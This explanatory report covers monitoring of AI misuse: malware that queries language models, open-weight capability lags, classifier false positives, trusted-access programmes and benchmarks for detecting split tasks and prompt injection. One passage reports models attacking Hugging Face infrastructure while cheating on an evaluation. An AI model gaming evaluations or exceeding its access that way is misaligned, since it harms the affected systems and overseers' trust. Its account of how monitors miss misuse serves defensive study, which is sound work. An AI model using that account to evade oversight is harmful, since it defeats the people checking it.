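A malware sample revealed the clearest hostile use of an open-weight model. In June 2025, Google identified a program that APT28, a Russian government-backed hacking group, was using against Ukraine. Google calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency team reported it as LAMEHUG. It posed as an image generator while it used a language model to generate commands for collecting documents and system information from the victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this was the first time it had seen malware query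 a language model in a live operation.

APT28's program used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It sent its requests, probably with stolen credentials, to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The case is therefore evidence that an open-weight model was misused, but not that it was run on a private machine. A hosting company could in principle have logged the requests and noticed that they came from a stolen account.

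PromptLock, a ransomware program, sent its requests through Ollama to a local copy of gpt-oss:20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, according to CyberScoop. Researchers at the security company ESET discovered it on 25 August 2025 on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. The first headlines presented it as AI-powered ransomware found "in the wild". According to Infosecurity Magazine, ESET stressed that it had not seen PromptLock in any attack. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* explains that the program turned out to come from an academic study. Analysts could identify the model and the method from the sample, but they could easily have mistaken a research project for a crime.

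Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes another demonstration, an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly \$1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. The test does not show that criminals have used open-weight models this way.

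In other cases, investigators can tell that an attacker used AI but not which model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google found their code before they could use it widely. Google was highly confident that a model had helped, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini and named no other. The evidence is consistent with either a local model or one hosted by a competitor.

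An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more evidence, but the company still could not identify the model the attacker used. An autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. Investigators used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack, including which credentials the agents had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggests the attacker could have used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

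OpenAI provided the answer. Its own models had carried out the attack while trying to cheat in an evaluation, and its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally. If the attacker had run a model on a private server, no provider would have had records that could answer the question.

None of these cases documents a criminal running an open-weight model on a private machine in a real attack. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because each discovery depended on a file, a victim or a provider that had something to examine. Someone who uses a local model to draft fraudulent emails leaves only the emails, which may look the same whichever model wrote them.

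Investigators can learn much more from misuse of a hosted model. An Iranian state-sponsored group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. Google would not have seen the script if TEMP.Zagros had used a local model.

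### How much capability is outside monitoring

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, which is the number of months between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model with a similar score. For example, GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and performed about as well on AISI's shorter cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Its lag on those tasks was four months.

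In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the most capable models by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests of general capability. The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, AISI tested two leading Chinese models on cyber tasks and estimated their lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The new estimate combines results from 70 tasks that each required a specific skill and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

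| Source and date | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Specific cyber skills | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Specific cyber skills | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability index | 6–7 months |

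DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the network attack than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not among the best at the time, so its lag on that test is longer than the headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

The October figure does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests. GLM-5.2's lag differed by nearly three months even between AISI's own two tests. But the gap may have widened, because closed models made unusually large advances in cyber capability in April 2026. AISI had warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would match those advances.

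Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example of how quickly cyber capabilities can spread. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on joint tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, according to TechInformed.

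The simulated network had no active defenders, and a real attacker would first need to get into a network. Kimi K3 failed to produce the most serious type of browser attack in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average.

Because of the lag, only the newest capabilities are limited to hosted models, which providers can monitor. With a lag of six months, open-weight models can now do what the best hosted models could do six months ago, at least on the tasks in the test, and people can run them without any monitoring. The lag hardly matters for work that older models already did well, such as writing a convincing phishing email.

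Hardware limits who can run the largest open-weight models at home, since they need several specialised processors. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Renting access to a hosted copy is often cheap. AISI estimated that a long cyber test cost about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.6, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. But the host can monitor how a rented copy is used.

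### How local use distorts the statistics

Local misuse also makes a provider's figures harder to interpret. Suppose 100 people misuse a hosted model and the provider detects all of them. If 40 move to local models and carry on, recorded misuse falls by 40%, while actual misuse is unchanged. A provider that had just introduced a stricter safeguard might wrongly conclude that it had stopped those 40 people, because its logs would look the same if it had. Recorded misuse would also fall by 40% if the provider detected only half of the abusers, as long as those who left were as easy to detect as the rest.

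The distortion is more complicated if careful abusers are more likely to leave. Suppose that before the move, the provider detects 10 of the 40 abusers who will leave and 45 of the 60 who will stay. The table shows what happens after the move if the monitor stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers on the hosted service | 100 | 60 |
| Abusers detected | 55 | 45 |
| Recall on the hosted service | 55% | 75% |
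| Share of all 100 abusers detected | 55% | 45% |

The monitor appears to have improved by 20 percentage points, but it now detects fewer people. Even a perfect measurement of recall on hosted traffic would not show that drop. The figures also leave out anyone who started with a local model and never had an account.

It is unclear how often people switch from commercial models to local ones, but some evidence suggests that not everyone has. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that criminals and state-backed hackers were still using commercial models and were building elaborate systems to get anonymous access to the premium versions. They would have little reason to do this if free local models served them equally well. Xanthorox's reliance on commercial APIs suggests the same.

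Google can observe people who try to use hosted models much more easily than people who have stopped. Its report does not include a count of hackers who have switched to local models, so a substantial minority could have done so. Some actors also use several providers, so a user who disappears from one service may still be active on another.

In one well-documented case, a legitimate user moved from hosted to local models. When Hugging Face analysed the July attack, it first sent the evidence to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The commercial providers' logs would presumably show a series of alarming requests that suddenly ended, much as they would if an attacker had given up or moved to a local model.

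### Benefits for defenders and privacy

Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the attack records on Hugging Face's own systems. The company says the AI analysis took a few hours, while the same work would usually take days. It advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack.

Privacy is valuable in ordinary work too. A law firm that cannot let a vendor store its clients' documents for 30 days can run a model in its own offices, without relying on anyone's promise to delete them. AISI adds that users can adapt open-weight models to particular tasks and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including work at AISI, requires access to a model's parameters.

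People disagree about whether these benefits justify publishing the most capable models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, who argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. It also quotes Papadatos, who calls this overstated and says the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. He points out that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware groups, which can change their tactics in a week.

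Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that an open-weight model can help a defender, but the company has its own computing infrastructure and many AI specialists. A hospital with a small IT department would find it much harder to do the same during an attack. It would probably benefit more if commercial providers could recognise and allow legitimate security work. Providers' safeguards had blocked Hugging Face because its requests, like an attacker's, were full of real attack commands, and the company reported the problem to them.

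## Misuse that looks the same as legitimate use

The providers that blocked Hugging Face could not tell from the commands alone whether the sender was carrying out an attack or investigating one. Some harmful requests have the same text as legitimate ones and differ only in who sends them and what that person does with the answer. Larger samples and longer storage do little to help tell them apart, because they mostly supply more text of the same kind.

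### The same request for different purposes

Security testing is a common example. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester and a thief may both ask a model whether a login page has a known flaw. The tester's work is legal because the owner of the page agreed to it, usually in a contract the model has no access to. The tester can mention the contract, but the thief can claim to have one too.

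Even knowing who the user is may not be enough to tell misuse from legitimate use. Anthropic describes an attacker with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. The attacker claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of \$2,000 and \$5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the same person did both legitimate and criminal work on the same companies.

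Translation requests raise the same problem. A shop and a fraudster might both want a Polish version of "Please update your payment details before Friday". The correct translation is the same for both, and the fraud depends on the link that someone adds later. Requests for software can be just as ambiguous. A market researcher and a surveillance unit might both want a program that collects social media posts. When two Iranian units linked to security agencies used Claude for surveillance, it refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic says its safeguards let through many requests for the software behind the surveillance.

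In biology, harmless research can require dangerous materials. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom. According to the broadcaster KEYT, Anthropic warned that such overlaps can give people with harmful aims a kind of "plausible deniability".

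Clustering cannot separate these users, because it groups conversations by meaning and their conversations mean the same thing. The tester and the thief would be in the same cluster, with the same accurate description and probably the same concern score. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot determine for certain what a user intends, and that it may miss misuse when the user's real purpose differs from the stated one. Clio also analyses only conversations, so it cannot show what people did afterwards.

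### Evidence that does not change the odds

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let *M* stand for misuse, *L* for legitimate use and *E* for the evidence. Then

$$\frac{\Pr[M \mid E]}{\Pr[L \mid E]} = \frac{\Pr[M]}{\Pr[L]} \times \frac{\Pr[E \mid M]}{\Pr[E \mid L]}$$

The left side is the odds of misuse given the evidence. It equals the odds before seeing the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the evidence appears with misuse as with legitimate use.

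Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to test a login page, and one of them plans to break in. The odds of misuse are 1 to 999. An analyst then notices that a request mentions an authorised test. If 80% of testers write this and attackers copy them equally often, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.8}{0.8} = \frac{1}{999}$$

The probability of misuse is still 0.1%. A hundred more details would not change it, as long as each was equally common in both groups.

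The topic of a request can still be informative. Someone who asks about flaws in login pages is more likely to be an attacker than someone who asks for a cake recipe, so the topic may be why the probability is as high as 0.1%. But if the 1,000 requests are otherwise alike, the monitor can't tell from the text which one came from the attacker. A provider that blocks all of them to stop the attacker also blocks 999 people doing their jobs.

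Clues in the text can also become less useful over time. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer distinguished low-risk from high-risk actors. How the actors coordinated their work mattered more. The study compared banned accounts with one another, not with legitimate users, but it suggests that an expert-sounding request is now weaker evidence about who sent it.

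### Why most alarms can be false

Now suppose a check does separate abusers from other users very well, with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The base rate, meaning how common misuse is before any check, is one abuser per 100,000 users.

Among 10 million users there are 100 abusers, and the check flags 99 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 legitimate users, or about 10,000 people. The share of flags that are right is therefore

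$$\frac{99}{99 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.0098$$

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users are abusers. A flag still raises the probability of misuse almost a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 0.98%. But a provider that banned everyone it flagged would remove about 100 innocent customers for every abuser. Reviewing the flagged accounts instead, at 15 minutes each, would take staff about 2,500 hours.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. The table uses the same check throughout.

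| Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% |

A group selected for investigation is near the bottom of the table. Suppose a tip leads investigators to 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to abusers. The check flags 99 of the abusers and, on average, about one of the 900 innocent users. So a check can work well once investigators have narrowed the search, even if it would be useless for automatic bans across the whole service.

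The group has to be identified from different evidence, though. Rerunning the same check on accounts it has already flagged adds no information, and a second model that reads the same text may make many of the same mistakes.

The innocent users in a selected group may also be unusually hard to tell apart from the abusers. If investigators picked the 1,000 accounts because their owners had asked for attack code, most of the innocent ones probably belong to security professionals. The false positive rate among them might be 10% instead of 0.1%. The check would then flag 90 innocent users along with the 99 abusers, and only 52% of the flags would be right. If the innocent users' requests were identical to the abusers', the check would flag 99% of the innocent users too, and only 10% of the flags would be right, which is no better than picking accounts at random.

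### What better classifiers can fix

Some false alarms are unrelated to hidden intentions. Tamkin and colleagues found several kinds when they compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with Clio's concern scores. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters.

The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or job application. The researchers suspect that the personal details in these documents made the requests look like attempts to track someone, which Anthropic forbids. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions about security or networks, and conversations about the fighting abilities of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. They made the opposite mistake when they missed translations of explicit text.

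A correlation of 0.71 means that one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The correlation compares cluster averages, so it does not measure how often the two methods agreed about individual conversations. A classifier could flag the wrong conversations in a cluster and still flag the expected number.

The concern scores that the researchers treated as the truth also came from a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison can reveal mistakes that only one of the two methods makes, but a mistake they share counts as agreement. Both methods judged the text of the conversation, so they would probably give the tester's request and the thief's the same rating, and the comparison would show no problem.

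Developers can fix the Dungeons & Dragons error because a fantasy battle reads differently from a real threat. Anthropic's work on its Fable models shows how far such improvements can go. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the blocking became a running joke among users and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

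In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to Opus 5 by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but did not give a recall figure in its announcement.

The change mostly helped students, medical staff and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still passed on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unsuitable for professional biology research. Legitimate and harmful work in these fields can look the same, so better training on the text may not be enough to tell them apart.

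Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 find software flaws, but not write programs that exploit them. A provider can always reduce false positives by allowing more requests, but if attackers make the same requests, it has to accept some risk or learn more about who is asking.

### Verified identity

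OpenAI was checking the identity of some organisations in 2025. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that these checks were simple but verified the organisation, not each user. OpenAI has since added checks on individuals who want access to its advanced cybersecurity features. They include a government ID check and the kind of "know your customer" check banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

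A user's name lets a provider look up information that isn't in the conversation, such as the user's employer, though the name alone doesn't reveal what the user intends. Knowing the name also makes it harder for a banned user to return under another one.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows a limit of identity checks. The report's five biology cases involved researchers doing advanced work that could help someone develop biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. An identity check might have confirmed only that they were researchers.

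Users also have to trust the provider with sensitive documents. Anthropic's help page on its scheme for security professionals, *Cyber Verification Program*, tells individuals to have a passport or similar document ready and says they may need to take a live selfie.

### Trusted access for security work

Trusted-access programmes use a person's identity and evidence about their work to decide who gets help that the provider refuses to others. An example with invented numbers shows why this can work even when the requests are identical. Suppose 100,000 people ask for help with attack code, and 100 of them are attackers. All of them apply to a programme that approves 95% of the legitimate users and 5% of the attackers.

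| | Legitimate users | Attackers | Attackers as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 94,905 | 5 | About 1 in 19,000 |
| Not approved | 4,995 | 95 | About 1 in 54 |

The provider can now treat the same request differently depending on which group the sender is in. But even in the group without approval, 98% of the people are legitimate. In practice this group would be even larger, because many professionals would never apply for approval.

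Anthropic changed its programme in October 2026 from a single level of access to three.

| Level | Type of work | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
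| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must show that its organisation has a security programme and that its testers are qualified. It must also promise that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The login-page request did not include information about approval. The team's promise provides it only in general terms, so the model still cannot check whether the owner of a particular page has agreed.

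Monitoring therefore continues after approval. Anthropic requires data retention in the programme to detect bad actors, although some organisations are exempt for now. Extortion, mass destruction of data and requests with a stated malicious purpose remain forbidden at every level. Strict login rules are also necessary, because anyone who steals an approved account gains its extra access.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key. OpenAI says even approved users can be blocked, for instance when a request is too ambiguous for the system to complete safely. Approval makes an innocent explanation more likely but doesn't prove it in every case.

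There is little public evidence about how well these programmes select people. The companies' help pages list the requirements, but not how many attackers applied or how many approved users later caused harm. OpenAI gave the American and British AI institutes access to one of its cyber models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Such tests can show what an approved user could do with the model, but not whether OpenAI approves the right people.

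The selection process can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It did not promise to approve the new applications.

Fair access is a serious concern because restrictions based on plausible signs of risk can still exclude an honest defender over where they live or who their customers are. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and whether someone could force the organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

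Small firms may also struggle to qualify. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic limits the harm of a refusal by letting applicants reapply after seven days and keep using its ordinary models in the meantime.

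### Trusted access for biology

Biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. A hospital that develops vaccines would have an obvious reason to ask about viruses, while a marketing firm would have to explain its interest.

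OpenAI also has to consider people who misuse an honest institution's access. It asks organisations to confirm that they have a way to report misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. A scientist's colleagues may know that the scientist has no project involving a certain virus, but a provider could hardly learn this from the scientist's questions.

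The programmes have grown quickly. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, since September 2026, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive biology safeguards.

OpenAI says its requirements help it distinguish credible researchers from people with no scientific need, but gives no figures to support this. The burden on researchers outside the programmes is easier to establish, since OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some people doing beneficial work. Researchers without an institution are probably affected most.

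### Infrastructure shared with known attackers

Investigators can use network and account records to distinguish users whose requests look alike. Anthropic investigated an operation in China that produced briefings on dissidents for government officials, and found a second group of accounts through infrastructure it shared with the first. Many organisations ask for news summaries, so the individual requests might not have revealed this link.

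In one of the biology cases, a researcher hid their location and used an automatically generated account, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Neither fact would have appeared in a scientific question.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many other people share the same infrastructure. Suppose 30 abusers send their requests through one network address. If the address belongs to a virtual private network (VPN), which sends many customers' traffic through shared addresses, 10,000 innocent people might use it too, and only 0.3% of its users would be abusers. If it belongs to a private server with one innocent user, 97% of its users would be abusers.

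Anthropic found the same commercial VPN address in two related surveillance cases. A shared address is a reasonable lead, particularly if the accounts also behave alike, but it would be weak evidence against anyone else who uses it. Journalists and people in countries with censorship often depend on VPNs. A provider that treated every VPN user as suspicious would mostly burden people with good reasons for privacy.

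Shared platforms cause a similar problem. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic also traced requests to a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Blocking such a platform because of one user would cut off all the others.

### Reports from victims

Victims can report what happened after the conversation, which is the other missing information. If a bank's customers receive a fraudulent message and the bank sends a copy to the provider, investigators can search for the account that produced it. An exact match would be strong evidence, because the translation that the account requested is now known to be part of a fraud.

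Investigators already combine outside evidence with their own records. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests, and Microsoft published its own report on the same method in July 2026. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude to build and run its tools, while outside researchers could study what happened to the targets. However, Anthropic does not say that a victim's report started its investigation.

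Reports usually arrive after the harm, and most victims cannot tell which model an attacker used. A search of stored conversations may also include those of people under no suspicion, though searching for one exact message intrudes on fewer people than searching for everyone who discussed the subject.

Some reports will be false or malicious. A company might falsely accuse a competitor, or a government might describe a dissident's newsletter as fraud. Providers can ask for proof, but some victims can supply much more than others. A large company may have server logs and a security team to explain them, while a pensioner who lost money to a translated message may have only the message.

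## How to estimate what monitoring misses

When a victim reports a fraud, the provider may discover that it banned the account responsible months ago, or that it never noticed the account at all. Without such reports, its records contain only the misuse that it found. Suppose a provider detects 800 abusers in a year. With a recall of 80%, there were 1,000 abusers and it missed 200. With a recall of 10%, there were 8,000 and it missed 7,200. If *D* is the number of abusers detected and *r* is the recall, the total is

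$$N = \frac{D}{r}$$

The provider knows *D* but has to estimate *r* or *N*. It can plant known cases in its traffic, test its monitor on a shared benchmark, or compare its list of cases with one that outsiders compiled independently.

### How providers found the cases they publish

AI companies' threat reports about misuse they have stopped give some idea of how they found it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team behind its reports, lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. It does not give the number of cases from each source, and "detection tools" could include both classifiers and aggregate analysis.

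Descriptions of individual cases also often omit how the investigation began. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers seven operations, including romance scams and covert political campaigns, but explains this for only one. That operation was "No Bell", in which a ChatGPT user probably based in Russia wrote articles about African politics, and OpenAI got the lead from Meta.

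Google's reports draw partly on Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for victims. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes one of these investigations, in which an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials from third parties in less than six hours.

| Report | Case | How the company found it |
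|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | "No Bell" | Tip from Meta |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Six other operations | Not stated |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Sustained activity, but no tool named |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Second group of accounts writing briefings on dissidents | Account investigation |
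| Anthropic, September 2026 | Five hacking and credential-theft operations | Not stated |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program | Discovery by the security company ESET |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Criminals' plan to exploit an unknown software flaw | Google's analysis of the attackers' code |
| Google, September 2026, as told by Help Net Security | Credential theft from a hijacked cloud system | Investigation at the victim |
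| Google, September 2026, as told by Help Net Security | Server managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets | Server left exposed on the internet |

Eleven of these 19 cases have no stated route, and GTG-1002 has only a partial one. The table covers only some of the cases in Anthropic's and Google's reports, so the proportion is a rough guide.

No company credits aggregate analysis or a classifier with finding any of the 19 cases. This is weak evidence against those tools, because they could have found any of the 11 that are unexplained. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a hacking group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts about known software flaws. Clustering is good at showing this kind of volume, but Google does not say how it first noticed the group.

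Six of the seven disclosed routes began with evidence from outside the provider's own conversations. That may partly reflect what companies are willing to publish. Explaining how a monitor noticed an account could help the next abuser avoid it, a risk that doesn't arise when a company credits Meta for a tip. A provider could reduce this problem by publishing only totals, such as the number of cases that began with a classifier or a tip.

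Even with complete information about these cases, we would learn little about ordinary misuse. Anthropic writes that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones.

### What counts of banned accounts measure

Providers also publish some totals. Over about a year, Anthropic banned the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them, but it does not say how many each identified. OpenAI says it has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. But CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it banned in the Russian and Iranian operations it reported in October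 2026.

The number of accounts a provider bans measures enforcement. If that number doubles in a year, misuse may have doubled, or the provider may have hired more investigators. The count also includes any innocent users the provider banned by mistake.

The number of accounts is a poor measure of how many people are involved. The person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news had 29 accounts, while the resale service had more than a dozen customers on one. OpenAI also banned a single account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a programme of covert influence campaigns. That programme appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts.

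OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an operation that probably came from Russia, and says that abusers increasingly use several companies' models. Adding up the providers' totals would therefore count some abusers more than once. Abusers who use stolen API keys could instead go uncounted. According to Anthropic, one attacker linked to ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks. Cancelling that key might add nothing to the number of banned abusers, because it belonged to the victim.

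The totals also give every case the same weight. OpenAI's 40 networks include a fake Israeli think tank that barely reached anyone. The Russian operation in the October report probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly, and OpenAI gave it the second-highest rating on a scale of impact. The provider's logs are not always a reliable guide to impact either. CNA reports that the Russian operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

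### Planted tests

A provider can measure recall directly if it knows in advance which conversations are harmful. Testers write synthetic misuse and send it from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the staff who run the monitor which conversations are planted. After a month, they count how many of the planted cases the staff found. Mehta's *CanaryBench* uses planted contact details in a similar way.

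Suppose the staff find 150 of 200 planted cases, a recall of 75%. With a test of this size, chance alone could move the result by about 6 percentage points in either direction. If the provider detected 300 real abusers in the same month, dividing 300 by 0.75 gives an estimated total of 400, so it missed about 100.

This estimate assumes that real misuse is as easy to find as the planted cases, but testers can plant only what they can imagine. Suppose 60% of real abusers behave like the planted ones, while the other 40% do something nobody anticipated and the monitor catches only 5% of them. The true recall is then

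$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.47$$

The 300 detected abusers now imply a total of about 640, so the provider missed about 340 people instead of 100. The planted test would still have given a recall of 75%.

Even if the staff find all 50 planted cases, the monitor could miss up to about 6% of similar cases, at the 95% confidence level.

To test aggregate monitoring, the testers have to plant a pattern. A single harmful conversation mostly tests the classifiers, whereas 500 similar requests from 50 accounts would test whether clustering reveals a coordinated operation. Testers can also plant lone actors and split tasks. They know where each planted conversation is, so they can follow it through the analysis and see where the monitor lost it. The results for 100 planted operations might look like this:

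| What happened | Operations |
|---|---|
| No conversation entered the sample | 40 |
| The conversations joined larger clusters | 30 |
| They formed a cluster that nobody opened | 15 |
| An analyst opened the cluster but judged it harmless | 5 |
| The staff found the operation | 10 |

These invented figures would be more useful to the provider than a recall of 10% alone. Hiring more analysts would help find the 15 operations in unopened clusters, but the provider would need a larger sample to find the 40 outside it.

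The accounts are probably the hardest part of the test to fake. If the testers open them all on the same day and pay with the same company card, the staff might notice that pattern rather than the misuse, and the measured recall would be too high. A planted fraud also has no victims to report it and no criminal partners whose messages might leak, so the test measures what the monitor finds from traffic and could understate what the provider finds with outside help.

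Someone with access to the list also has to check cases before the company shares them with anyone outside. Otherwise, the police could receive a report about a violent person who does not exist.

### A shared benchmark

If each provider writes its own planted cases, a recall of 90% at one company and 60% at another may mean only that the second company wrote harder cases. A shared benchmark tests every monitor on the same cases. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) introduces one built from about 6,200 synthetic records of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). It covers split tasks, in which the user is the attacker, and prompt injection, in which someone else puts a harmful instruction in material that an honest user's agent reads, such as an email.

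| Part of the benchmark | Records | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | 1,165 | 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones |
| Split tasks with unrelated requests mixed in | 582 | Harmful tasks |
| Refusals | 1,644 | Copies of harmful tasks in which the agent refuses at some point |
| Prompt injection | 2,828 | 1,881 in which the agent obeys the harmful instruction and 947 in which it refuses |

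The monitors read each record as it unfolds and rate how suspicious it looks from 1 to 10. An alarm counts as timely only if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that completes the attacker's goal. In one record, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless, and one at message 71 would be too late to stop the theft.

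Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them, all of which used the open-weight model Gemma 4 and had a false positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks: recall | Split tasks: timely alarms | Prompt injection: recall | Prompt injection: timely alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
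| The intent of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable setting | No usable setting |
| The agent's current action, in light of the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Relevant quotes from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor that judged the conversation's intent had the highest recall of the four on split tasks but was almost useless against prompt injection. Even at its strictest setting, it flagged 63% of the harmless records. A provider that tested it only on split tasks would badly underestimate how much it missed.

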